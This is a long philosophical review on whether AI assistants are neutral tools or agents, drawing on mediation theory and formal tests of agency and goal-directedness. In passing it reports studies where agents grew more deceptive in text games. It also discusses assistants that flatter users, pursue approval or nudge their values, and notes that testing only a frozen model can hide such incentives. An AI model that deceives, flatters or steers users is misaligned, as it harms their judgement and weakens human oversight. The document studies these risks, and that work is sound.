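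*On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) goes further and argues that technology is never neutral. It calls every technology "double-charged", meaning that it pulls towards both good and evil, often unequally. A version published by OEB uses swords and ploughshares as examples. People make swords to harm and ploughshares to grow food, but a sword can also defend the innocent. On this view, the fact that nuclear power has both civilian and military uses is a practical observation and doesn't show that the technology is neutral.

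A defender of the neutrality thesis could argue that the two charges cancel out. Heyndels doubts that such sums make sense. Even if they did, the total would not necessarily be zero for every artefact. We would have to work it out case by case, which the thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does the case against neutral AI need an agent?

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use Pitt's own definition of values to argue against him. If values rank options and motivate a choice, a razor has none, because it chooses nothing. But an AI agent ranks the actions open to it and takes the one it ranks highest. If designers build a model of a moral value into that ranking, and the agent then reliably acts in line with the value, Swoboda and Lauwaert say the agent embodies it.

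Swoboda and Lauwaert's evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which other researchers had labelled the players' actions for killing, stealing, deception and other wrongs. Those researchers tried two ways of making agents behave better. In the first, a separate language model scored how immoral each available action was, and a high score lowered the agent's expected reward for that action. This "artificial conscience" improved the agent's record on ten kinds of wrong but worsened it on deception, betrayal and trespassing. The second method told the language model GPT-4 to play as a good and moral person. This improved its record on everything except deception, which became slightly worse. These 2023 results show that designers can shift an agent's moral behaviour, but they only weakly support the claim that AI can embody honesty, one of the values Swoboda and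 Lauwaert name, because deception got worse under both methods.

Swoboda and Lauwaert leave other AI systems aside because people usually stand between those systems and their effects, and can make up for a system's poor moral judgement. The case for tool AI relies on the same human check, so an assistant that only answers questions seems to fall outside their argument.

However, little in the argument depends on the system being an agent. Swoboda and Lauwaert take the neutrality thesis to mean that a design alone never gives reason to expect results in line with a value. An assistant trained by its developers to refuse requests for racist jokes is a counterexample, even though it only writes text. In the GPT-4 experiment, the language model also produced text, which a surrounding program treated as a move in the game. The instruction to be good had already changed which text the model was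 likely to produce, and would have the same effect if a person were reading the reply.

One example in the paper seems to block this extension. A cash machine shows customers their true balance, but Swoboda and Lauwaert deny that it embodies honesty, because it has no internal representation of moral concepts. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the neutrality thesis, since a cash machine's design gives excellent reason to expect a true balance. If expected results are enough to make a system value-laden, then both the cash machine and the assistant are value-laden. If the system must also represent moral concepts, the cash machine does not qualify, but a language model that can apply a written rule about honesty to a new case may well do so. Neither standard requires the system to pursue a goal in the world.

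Without an agent, the value takes effect differently. An agent in a game acts on its own ranking, whereas an assistant's ranking of possible replies affects the world only through a reader, who may ignore the reply. Because the effect depends partly on how people respond, only experiments with people can show whether a particular assistant makes some outcome more likely.

### Two questions and the people behind the tool

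Whether a system is neutral and whether it is a tool are separate questions. The spiked bench is plainly not neutral, yet it is clearly not an agent, since it computes nothing, pursues no goal and works only as a physical obstacle. So rejecting the neutrality thesis does not refute the idea of tool AI. Karnofsky proposed that an AI should report plans and leave the decision to people, which does not require every way of reporting a plan to have the same effect on the reader.

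The inference from "it's only a tool" to "any harm comes from the user" fails. It depends on the popular form of the neutrality thesis, in which values enter only when a technology is used. Pitt's own form doesn't support it, because he places values in people's decisions, which include the designer's as well as the user's. *On Good and Evil* calls the neutrality thesis a failed attempt to shift all responsibility from designers and producers to users, and treats gun policy in the United States as a tragic example.

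Responsibility is another good reason to use the word "tool". Replying to Harari's claim that AI is an agent, Margaryan objects that talk of AI as a rival takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that this agency really goes to the people who design and control the machines. If a bank says that "the AI decided" to refuse a loan, an applicant may not think to ask who chose the data, who set the threshold and who could change it. Calling the system a tool prompts those questions, because tools have makers and owners. Margaryan rejects the label "collaborator" on related grounds, citing critics who argue that collaboration requires partners capable of moral responsibility, and that current AI systems are not.

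Margaryan uses "tool" to mean that people should set the purposes and stay in charge, which does not commit her to the view that technology is neutral. She quotes the sociologist Simon Lindgren, who describes AI as a bearer of ideologies, and she warns that people can become dependent on the logic their tools encode.

Saying "the AI decided" or "it's only a tool" can hide the developer's responsibility by shifting blame to the machine or the user. Heyndels thinks that those who create new technologies for large numbers of people have a great responsibility to look for harmful consequences, and that not knowing about a harm is sometimes no excuse. Blaming the developer doesn't clear the user, either. When someone follows reckless advice from an assistant, both that person and the company that trained the assistant to sound so sure may have been careless.

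### What the assistant mentions first

The person with the job offer asks version A, which has only the current conversation to work from, whether to move. The reply has to start somewhere, perhaps with the salary, the partner who hates the idea or the cost of renting in the new city, and it might sound excited or wary. A developer could randomize the order to balance any effect of order across many users, but this person would still read only one order. The assistant could instead begin by asking what matters most to them, which leaves more to the user but also invites them to think first about their own wishes.

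Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment close to this situation. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that the person and their partner liked. Participants worked through three dilemmas, wrote their advice on each and then answered questions about which values mattered to them. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text about it written by AI models.

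The researchers tried hard to keep the chatbots from steering the decision. They gave all three the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action, argue for a value or settle the matter. Every conversation opened with the same request for "the main things worth weighing", and participants then typed freely for up to about ten minutes.

Those who had talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and freedom, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. On a six-point scale, the gap between their average answers for the two kinds of values shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with readers of the fixed text. This is a small to medium effect, about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without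 AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

On the weaker reading, this is evidence that a chatbot strictly instructed not to take sides can still be value-laden, at least compared with the fixed text and for a few minutes. It probably wouldn't count as value-laden on Kroes and van de Poel's test, since nobody designed the conversations to promote personal ambition. But the experiment doesn't show which feature of the conversations caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues did not vary the tone of the chatbots or the order in which the chatbots raised considerations, and no group talked with a person. Perhaps any conversation about a dilemma makes people think more about personal goals. The researchers also didn't score which option participants recommended, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice.

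A short-lived shift could still matter to the person with the job offer, who may accept it the same evening. They would also find the shift hard to notice. Participants' opinions of the chatbot, including how much they trusted it, did not predict how far their values moved. This matters for Pitt's demand that somebody be able to identify a value by observation. Heyndels notes that a person who can't program could never tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer might. Even an expert could miss an assistant's tilt in one balanced-looking reply. The tilt may appear only when researchers compare many people who used different designs.

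Responsibility for the tone depends on who chose it. A person who types "talk me into it" has asked for encouragement. If they ask an open question and get encouragement anyway, the tone is a default that the developer either chose or left to post-training. Version B, which also stores memories, might be encouraging because this user seemed to like encouragement in the spring. The user didn't ask for that tone in this conversation, and no engineer picked it for them, but the developer decided that stored memories could set the tone.

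Version C's developers also trained it on users' ratings, so it may be encouraging because earlier users approved of encouragement. If so, its tone resembles Heyndels's totem pole, which people keep partly because of an effect that nobody intended. The company still chose to train on the ratings, and it can find out how they changed the model more easily than any user can.

Neutrality is easiest to test in version A. Its defaults are the same for everybody, so testers can put the same question to two designs and compare how people respond. Version B may push one user towards the move and another away from it. These effects could nearly cancel out in an average over all users even if hardly anyone received neutral advice, so testers would have to compare people whose stored histories differ.

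## Mediation theory on how tools change their users

The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment left every decision to the participants, yet for a few minutes the participants gave more weight to personal values such as achievement. Something like this would be expected by theorists of technological mediation, who study how a technology shapes the way its users perceive, act and judge, whatever they meant to use it for. They think every tool does this, so by the time users judge the advice they asked a tool for, it has already changed them slightly.

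The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* names the American philosopher Don Ihde as the main representative of this approach, which its supporters call postphenomenology. The entry credits the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek with refining the idea of mediation and adding a moral dimension to it.

### Ihde's four relations

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. Its central idea is that consciousness is always consciousness of something, so nobody can describe a person's experience apart from the world they are dealing with. Ihde asked what happens when people deal with the world through an artefact, so that "I–world" becomes "I–technology–world". Verbeek's *Postphenomenology* and a later chapter of his 2005 book *What Things Do* set out the four relations that Ihde distinguished.

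In an embodiment relation, people perceive the world through a technology and stop noticing the technology, as happens with eyeglasses. Ihde writes this as (I–technology) → world because the device has in effect become part of the perceiver. Perceiving this way can take skill, as when a dentist learns to feel a cavity through a metal probe.

In a hermeneutic, or interpretive, relation, people read a technology to learn about the world, written as I → (technology–world). A thermometer, for example, shows the temperature as a number. Looking at the number doesn't make anyone feel cold, and people need to know the scale to understand it.

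In an alterity (otherness) relation, written I → technology (–world), people treat the technology itself as a "quasi-other", responding to it partly as they would to a person. Verbeek's example is a railway ticket machine that answers questions about routes and alerts passengers to their mistakes.

Finally, in a background relation, written I (–technology/world), a technology shapes the setting of an experience without anyone paying attention to it. People seldom think about their central heating, for example, until it breaks down.

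Ihde held that mediation always strengthens some aspects of what people perceive and weakens others. A telescope shows details of the moon that nobody could otherwise see but cuts out the surrounding night sky. Advice can do this too. A table comparing two jobs draws attention to salary and rent, which have numbers, and away from how it felt to walk around the new city.

### Verbeek on people as products of mediation

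Verbeek thinks Ihde's diagrams are misleading. "I–technology–world" seems to show a person and a world that are both already formed, with the technology changing only how the person sees the world. In *Postphenomenology – Again?*, Ihde (2003) himself rejects a related picture from early modern philosophy, in which the self sits inside a dark box and sees only images of what is outside. He replaces this inner self with an active body already involved with its surroundings.

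According to Verbeek, people and the world they experience shape each other, and technologies help to shape both. Without his glasses he cannot drive or play the piano, so they affect what he can do as well as what he sees. Many ordinary objects are obstacles to a wheelchair user, who also talks to other people from a seated position and so relates to them differently. Verbeek concludes that people and their world are "the products of technological mediation", but he also says that people's relation to the world does not entirely determine who they are.

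His clearest moral example comes from a later book, *Moralizing Technology*. Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduces a 2012 symposium on the book. Nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practices. But once a scan can reveal a serious disease before birth, expectant parents face a decision that earlier parents did not, and even declining the scan is a decision. The scanner has changed what parents are responsible for, even though it easily counts as a tool because it only shows an image and leaves them to act.

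### Latour on shared action

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour made a related claim about action in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), starting with the American dispute over whether guns kill people or people do. One side thinks holding a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal, while the other thinks the gun only carries out what its owner already wanted. Latour says both sides wrongly treat the person and the gun as fixed before they come together.

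Suppose an angry person wants revenge, is too weak to get it and picks up a gun. The person may keep the original goal, in which case the gun was just a tool, or may end up doing what the gun is made to do. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear that matches neither the original goal nor the gun's function, as when someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. He calls this change "translation", and he uses the word "goal" loosely, to include an object's function.

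Latour also denies that the person acts alone, writing, "Action is a property of associated entities." Flying takes planes, airports and ticket counters, even though a headline may say only that a man has flown. Latour makes a similar point about a car that cannot move unless the driver wears a seat belt. A policeman watching the car would see the same lawful behaviour whether a sensor or the driver's habit had produced it.

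Latour (2002), in *Morality and Technology*, extends the argument to even the simplest tools. Someone who picks up a hammer sees possibilities they did not have in mind before. He writes that people often fail to notice how far a technique has shifted their intentions because "we have changed the end in changing the means". The online course provider FutureLearn describes a mild case from his work, in which a speed bump replaces a driver's aim of not endangering people with the aim of protecting the car's suspension.

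Latour wants researchers to describe people and things in the same terms. Verbeek disagrees. In his replies to the critics in Selinger's symposium, he keeps the distinction between people and things and rejects only the idea that we can understand one without the other.

### Where an AI assistant fits

The assistant that advises on the job offer fits several of Ihde's relations at once. It might describe the offer as a higher salary, a more expensive city and a partner who objects. The person reads this summary to learn about their own situation, much as they would read a thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity that other instruments can confirm, but the summary depends on which considerations the assistant includes and how much weight it gives each one.

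The assistant also addresses the person as "you", asks how they feel and answers their objections, which makes it a much more convincing quasi-other than a ticket machine. Its output is in effect an instrument reading, but it comes in the voice of a sympathetic listener, so the person may be slower to doubt it than to doubt a thermometer that seemed stuck. Verbeek has suggested treating even "social things" as mediators of perception and agency rather than as social actors. On that approach, the friendly voice is part of how the assistant presents the situation.

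The other two relations also appear. Version B retrieves its stored memories in the background. If the person has the assistant draft an email to the new employer, they are acting through it, which is close to embodiment.

Philosophers have begun to revise the scheme for such systems. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) reviews several of these revisions, including Hongladarom's idea of "double mediation", in which people perceive a world that a machine has already interpreted. This describes the job advice well, though the machine has also interpreted the person reading it.

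Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, finds all four relations in one imagined session, in which someone sketches a garden on a tablet while a large language model (LLM) writes new software around the drawing. The stylus works like part of the hand. A slider shows the garden in different seasons, which the user has to interpret. The system also suggests a water filter for the pond, as a collaborator might, and a simulation runs in the background. Rost argues that these relations overlap and shift too quickly for the old scheme, and adds a fifth, "co-disclosure", written Human ↔ LLM ↔ Computer. In this relation, the computer's functions come into being only as the person and the model respond to each other, so Rost thinks of the computer as a medium more than a tool. The garden is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence about real users, but it illustrates how goals can form during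 use, as when someone who began by drawing an oval ends up planning a filtered pond.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real users. Participants spent a month talking with Day, a chatbot that kept a profile of each person and had programmed goals for its conversations. In Ihde's terms, Day alternated between being a quasi-other and a medium that people hardly noticed. Of the 22 participants, 11 felt that it had its own agenda. When the researchers revealed the profiles and goals, all the participants reinterpreted their conversations, but they continued to say things like "Day wanted depth". Telling people that an assistant is only a tool may therefore do little to change how they respond to it.

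*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* offers an alternative to Ihde's scheme, prompted by generative AI. People relate to a technology as an instrument when using it takes skill and they can understand how it works. They relate to it as a device when it delivers a result by hidden means and with little effort, and as a companion when it stands in for another person or for themselves. Language makes the companion relation plausible with AI. People can relate to the same kind of technology in different ways. A mechanic who restores old cars may relate to a car as an instrument, while most drivers relate to theirs as a device.

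Whether an assistant is a tool in this sense depends partly on how each person uses it, so examining the assistant alone is not enough to tell. One user might ask version B for a list of moving costs, and another might confide in it every night. But an assistant could be a companion to its user and still be a tool in the safety sense.

### The argument against tool AI

Ihde, Verbeek and Latour developed these ideas before Karnofsky proposed tool AI, but they supply the materials for an argument against it:

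1. Tool AI is safe because people check its output against goals that they settled before using it.
2. Using a technology changes people's goals and how they see their situation.
3. So the goals that people check the output against are partly a result of using the tool.
4. So human choice is not an independent check on the tool.

The claim that using a tool changes people's goals is plausible, but the size of the change varies. A driver who asks for the quickest route normally still wants the quickest route after seeing the map. Latour's own account of the gun allows for cases in which the original goal survives.

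The argument's standard for tool AI is also too strict, because it requires people to have settled their goals in advance. Karnofsky expected people to look at a plan, adjust the program and run it again. People often discover what they want only when they see the options. The person with the job offer may not realise how much they miss the sea until the assistant asks about it, but the choice is still theirs. People's goals can change without undermining the human check, as long as they can still recognise and reject bad advice.

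The conclusion about independence is the weakest part. Parents, friends, books and language itself shape everyone's goals, so no human judgement is independent in the sense of being free from influence. If that were the standard, it would count equally against every form of human oversight, including oversight of agents. A more useful measure is how often bad advice gets past the person:

$$P(\text{bad advice and followed})=P(B)\times P(F\mid B).$$

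Using a tool weakens the human check if it raises P(F | B), the probability that the person follows the advice (F) given that it is bad (B). Mediation can raise or lower this probability. Reading glasses help people spot a bad clause in a contract, and an assistant that gives the best case against its own recommendation might help in the same way. An assistant that has spent months treating the person's caution as cowardice would probably raise the probability.

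Human choice may still be a useful check, but the argument shows that nobody can assume it stays equally good however long a person uses the tool. In his case for tool AI, Karnofsky compared what a program does with what an agent does, and said much less about what happens to the person who keeps consulting the program.

Mediation alone doesn't make a tool an agent either, since hammers and eyeglasses mediate but aren't agents. The same is true of objects designed to influence their owners. Selinger describes one of Verbeek's favourite examples, a couch with a pattern stitched invisibly into its velour. The pattern emerges as the fabric wears, which is supposed to make owners grow attached to the couch and keep it longer. The designers chose the pattern for its effect on people, but the couch does nothing further to produce that effect and can't adjust if an owner remains indifferent.

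### What adaptation adds

An adaptive assistant can try something else. Write uₜ for a user's beliefs, habits and wants after t uses of a tool, and m for the way the tool presents things. With a fixed tool, only the user changes:

$$u_{t+1}=F(u_t,\,m).$$

With an assistant that remembers its user, the way it presents things changes too:

$$u_{t+1}=F(u_t,\,m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=G(m_t,\,u_{t+1}).$$

F describes how use affects the person, and G describes how the system updates in response to the person. The mediation now fits one person and changes as that person does.

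This makes it harder to learn how the tool distorts things. Astronomers know that a telescope cuts out the surrounding sky, and they can look up without it. A dentist who has learned to use a probe can rely on that skill for years and teach it to others. But if version B's emphasis changes with the user's moods, what the user learned about its slant in March may no longer apply in June. Comparing experiences with a friend won't help much, because the friend's assistant has adapted to the friend.

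Suppose the person writes in March that they were lonely after their last move. Version B stores this and mentions loneliness whenever they bring up another city. They gradually come to see themselves as someone who copes badly with moving. They tell the assistant this, and it stores that too. By the time the job offer arrives, the stored profile matches the person's view of themselves, partly because the assistant kept repeating the profile. This can happen even if no process selected the assistant's replies for keeping the person at home, so the loop can weaken the human check without making version B an agent.

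Such loops can also correct mistakes. If the person tells version B that they have since become much better at making friends, its advice may improve. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high cannot use such feedback and will keep making the same error.

Yun and colleagues used software to infer participants' values from their conversations with Day, then showed them the results beside their own answers to a standard questionnaire. The two agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. Five of 20 participants preferred the AI's profile of them to their own, and some found its written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves.

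Some of them had good reason to prefer it. One participant realised that she had misread questions the AI had interpreted correctly, and another said that Korean norms had led her to choose answers in the middle of the scale. But several noticed themselves deferring to the machine. The study does not separate justified corrections from deference, so it can't show whether the portraits made people better or worse judges of what they want. Yun and colleagues use "weaponized empathy" for the danger that the memory and personalisation that make a system feel helpful will become a means of persuasion.

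In version A of the job assistant, such a loop ends with the chat, while in version B it can continue for months. Version C adds a slower loop through a model that all users share.

### Objections to mediation theory

Some critics think mediation theorists attribute agency to too many things. In Selinger's symposium, the philosopher Martin Peterson disputes Verbeek's claim that technologies have a kind of intentionality, or directedness, because they help shape people's experiences. Peterson argues that climbing the Matterhorn also shapes people's experiences, but this hardly gives the mountain morally relevant intentionality. Ibo van de Poel adds that a part need not share the properties of the whole. Even if a person and a gun together have agency, it doesn't follow that the gun has any, just as a person's ability to think doesn't show that their leg can think.

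Verbeek replies that he meant moral agency arises from people and things together, not that things are moral agents by themselves. He adds that people can still take responsibility for what they do with technology. This answers the charge of absurdity but doesn't help sort dangerous AI systems from safe ones. A person with a hammer and a person with an autonomous trading program are both human-technology combinations, but a regulator needs to know how they differ.

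Van de Poel offers a better starting point by comparing technologies to laws and social structures, which shape behaviour and deserve moral scrutiny although they are not moral agents. A sugar tax changes what people buy but has no intentions, and an assistant could influence people in a similar way. One can therefore accept most of what mediation theorists claim about influence and still distinguish tools from agents.

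Critics also say the theory neglects power and institutions. Longo and Kudina trace this debate, in which David Kaplan warned that postphenomenology risks being "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy and history. The diagram "I–technology–world" leaves out the company that decides to train version C on users' ratings and the investors who want those users to come back.

Verbeek has answered by drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault and treating power as part of mediation. Longo and Kudina argue that even private use has a public side. People who ask ChatGPT to describe them go on to dispute, edit and share the result, and so work out together what counts as a fair description. Longo and Kudina add that people can judge an algorithm without seeing its code, as ride-hailing drivers do when they learn to game surge pricing. But those drivers can discuss the same prices, whereas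 people who receive private advice tailored to their own histories have much less to compare.

*The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* records a more modest reply that many postphenomenologists never intended a theory of everything. That is fair, but it leaves economists and political theorists to ask whether a company's incentives are likely to make its assistant work against its users.

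Mediation theorists also have no agreed standard for telling good influence from bad. If every technology shapes its users, saying that an assistant shapes them is no criticism. Verbeek urges designers to anticipate how their products will mediate and to design "for the good". Ihde doubts that they can, because people keep using technologies in ways nobody planned. Verbeek accepts that mediation is unpredictable but thinks designers can make educated guesses. Neither says what would make one influence better than another.

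Verbeek comes closest to a standard in his account of freedom. For him, people are free when they understand how a technology influences them and take an active part in what it does to their lives, even if they remain under its influence. Peterson compares this redefinition to Orwell's Newspeak, while Verbeek says that it builds on established ideas of freedom in Foucault and Isaiah Berlin. Whether or not "freedom" is the right word, the standard can be applied to the job assistant. A user of version A can ask for the case against moving and see how much the advice changes. A user of version B can at least check the summary of stored memories, though it may be incomplete. Version C's users have no comparable way to find out how other people's ratings have changed the model. People can still suffer from an influence they understand, as many gamblers who know the odds do.

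## Formal tests of whether a system is an agent

Version B can repeat a person's worst view of themselves for months even if no process selected its replies for that effect. Whether it is a tool or an agent depends on that selection, so we need a way to tell whether it happened.

Testing whether a system is an agent requires asking how it would behave if circumstances changed, because it may produce a useful result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm might also set the most profitable price by luck, but one that chose its price to maximize profit would probably change it if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price.

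Kenton and colleagues used this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might face.

### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't (U). Going right therefore succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. An ordinary causal diagram of this situation is

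$$D\rightarrow X\rightarrow U.$$

The arrows show what influences what, but they would look the same if the wind were blowing the mouse about. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a partner, called its mechanism, which describes how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, that of U is where the cheese tends to be, and that of D is the mouse's policy. The test looks for arrows between mechanisms:

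1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed and see whether the policy changes. If someone moves the cheese to the left square and the mouse knows, it starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.
2. Find out what matters for its own sake. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it stands, it stops caring about the ice. Its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.
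3. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. If the policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what the choice would achieve.
4. When a policy passes these checks, label the choice a decision and label the variable that mattered for its own sake as what the agent pursues.

The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that it plays the same game repeatedly, with each change to a mechanism lasting enough rounds for the mouse to adjust. They prove that the procedure finds the right agents and goals if, among other assumptions, agents always choose optimally and experimenters can alter every mechanism. Nobody can meet those conditions with real users, so for an AI assistant the procedure is mainly a guide to which experiments would be informative.

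### What happens when people tire of flattery

For the job-advice assistant, let D be whether the reply encourages the person to move or urges caution, X be how the person feels after reading it, and U be whether they click thumbs-up. Suppose 70% of people give a thumbs-up to encouragement and 50% to caution, but tastes then change and the figures become 40% and 60%. The question is whether the assistant's rule for replying also changes.

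Version A's rule does not, because its weights are fixed and the clicks never reach it. Version A would keep encouraging people at the same rate for as long as the developer kept it in service. It would still become more cautious with someone who wrote "please don't flatter me", but only by applying the same rule to a different input.

Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to inform about a change in consequences, because one can simply tell them. But one can also tell a language model, which complicates the test. If a user explains that encouragement has already led them into two bad moves, version A may switch to caution, and whether that counts as adopting a new policy is partly a matter of definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal definition but treats agency as a matter of degree. In its scheme, a thermostat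 doesn't adapt at all, while a language model adapts through context, without changing its parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after a failed grasp adapts more deeply, and people adapt more deeply still, because they can reflect on how they learn.

To apply step 3, testers could give version A simulated users whose mood follows a script regardless of the replies. If the assistant still became warmer whenever the user did, it would be matching the user's mood, because its replies could not have improved that mood.

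With version B, the answer depends on whether the memory records how the user reacts to replies. A note about their camera housing doesn't. But if the memory notes that they responded well to encouragement and they later tire of it, the note may change, and the replies with it. Kenton and colleagues consider a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward for each pick. Its policy in each round depends on its choice and reward in the previous round, and the procedure correctly identifies it as an agent. A fixed model with a memory of what pleased one person could work in much the same way.

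In version C, the developers retrain the model on the new ratings, which produces a more cautious model. The model and its training process together pass the test as an agent that pursues users' approval. The released model alone does not pass, because between updates it is as fixed as version A.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater is rewired to cool the room. The existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, in reinforcement learning they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. They think the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process.

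| What testers count as the system | Version A (current conversation only) | Version B (adds stored memories) | Version C (adds training on users' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Weights and stored memories | No memories to add | An agent if it learns from memory which replies please the user | Same as version B |
| Weights, memories and training | An agent pursuing the approval of hired raters | Same as version A, plus any learning through memory | An agent pursuing the approval of its own users |

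The bottom row assumes that all three versions went through ordinary post-training on raters' preferences. It also shows that always counting the creation process makes every version part of some agent. The same is true of every thermostat, so the label "agent" no longer distinguishes between systems. But the test also identifies what each process pursues. For the thermostat it is the temperature of a room, for version A the approval of raters who have never met the person with the job offer, and for version C the approval of people in that person's position. A regulator would learn more from those answers than from the label.

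### A loophole that may not work

A developer might hope to keep version C's benefits without giving it an incentive to change people. Some researchers had proposed this for recommender systems, which were suspected of nudging people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, the recommender would pursue the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. It would then seem to gain nothing by changing those opinions.

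Kenton and colleagues found that whether the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way depends on where the predictions of their clicks come from. Engineers commonly fit the user model to past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people started to react differently, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommender's policy, which would make its influence on users goal-directed. The proposal was probably meant to use a different procedure, but its diagram did not show the difference.

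The same would be true of version C if its developers trained a separate model to predict ratings and then trained the assistant to score well with that model. The last step would no longer use live ratings, but the predictor would have learned from people whom earlier replies had flattered.

Kenton and colleagues also show that analysts can reach the wrong conclusion by looking at only one part of a system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the best estimate. If analysts treat only the critic as an agent, they find that its objective is accurate estimates and conclude that the system isn't aimed at influencing the world, though the system as a whole plainly is. Testers could make a similar mistake if a company submits only its frozen model.

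### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer and is hard to run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adds that the test does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same situation with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only when the drawing includes them. Two of the paper's researchers had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

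Their alternative draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two forecasts of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a utility function U with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single decision D with n options in a situation S, the formula is

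$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\pi'(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here π is the system's actual policy. For each level of success at U, the set Π_U contains the most random policy that reaches that level, because a less random policy would add assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. The measure is how much better the most predictive policy in Π_U predicts the system's behavior than random guessing does.

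In the worked example, cheese appears on the left or right with equal probability, and a mouse that can smell it moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy in the set also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, while guessing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So would one that always ran away from it, because always fleeing is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0.

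The example also applies to an assistant. Let S be what the person hopes to hear, let D be whether the assistant says it, and suppose people approve exactly when it does. Half of them hope to hear that they should move. An assistant that tells people what they hope to hear in 80% of conversations then scores 0.19 for pursuing approval. Version C might get that score because training on ratings taught it to please, and version A because it learned good manners from polite letters. We can't tell these cases apart from the score, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, whatever produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure applies only to the conditions under which the system was observed, and they suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might separate true goals from spurious ones.

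The score also depends on which outcomes testers measure. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for goals about its own output, if the class of goals is flexible enough. Testers would therefore learn very little from measuring whether a language model is goal-directed towards the text it writes. They have to measure something the text might bring about, such as approval or a change of mind. If they suspect a system of influencing people but don't know in which direction, they can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour.

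If people's decisions to renew a subscription depend only on how they feel after a conversation, one of the paper's theorems implies that an assistant must appear at least as goal-directed towards those feelings as towards renewals. Testers could therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in the feelings without waiting for the renewals.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they widened the goal from one square to four, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. Similarly, an assistant that pleases users who like nearly everything gives little evidence that it is trying to please them. But to compute the score, testers must run different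 policies and observe the results, which for an assistant means experimenting on people or on simulations of them.

### Willingness to use a skill

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't apply the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and calculate it as

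$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills}-\text{random result}}.$$

A model scores 0.8 if its towers average 17 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its skills would average 17.5 cm. The score is the 2 cm it gained over random choices divided by the 2.5 cm it could have gained. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

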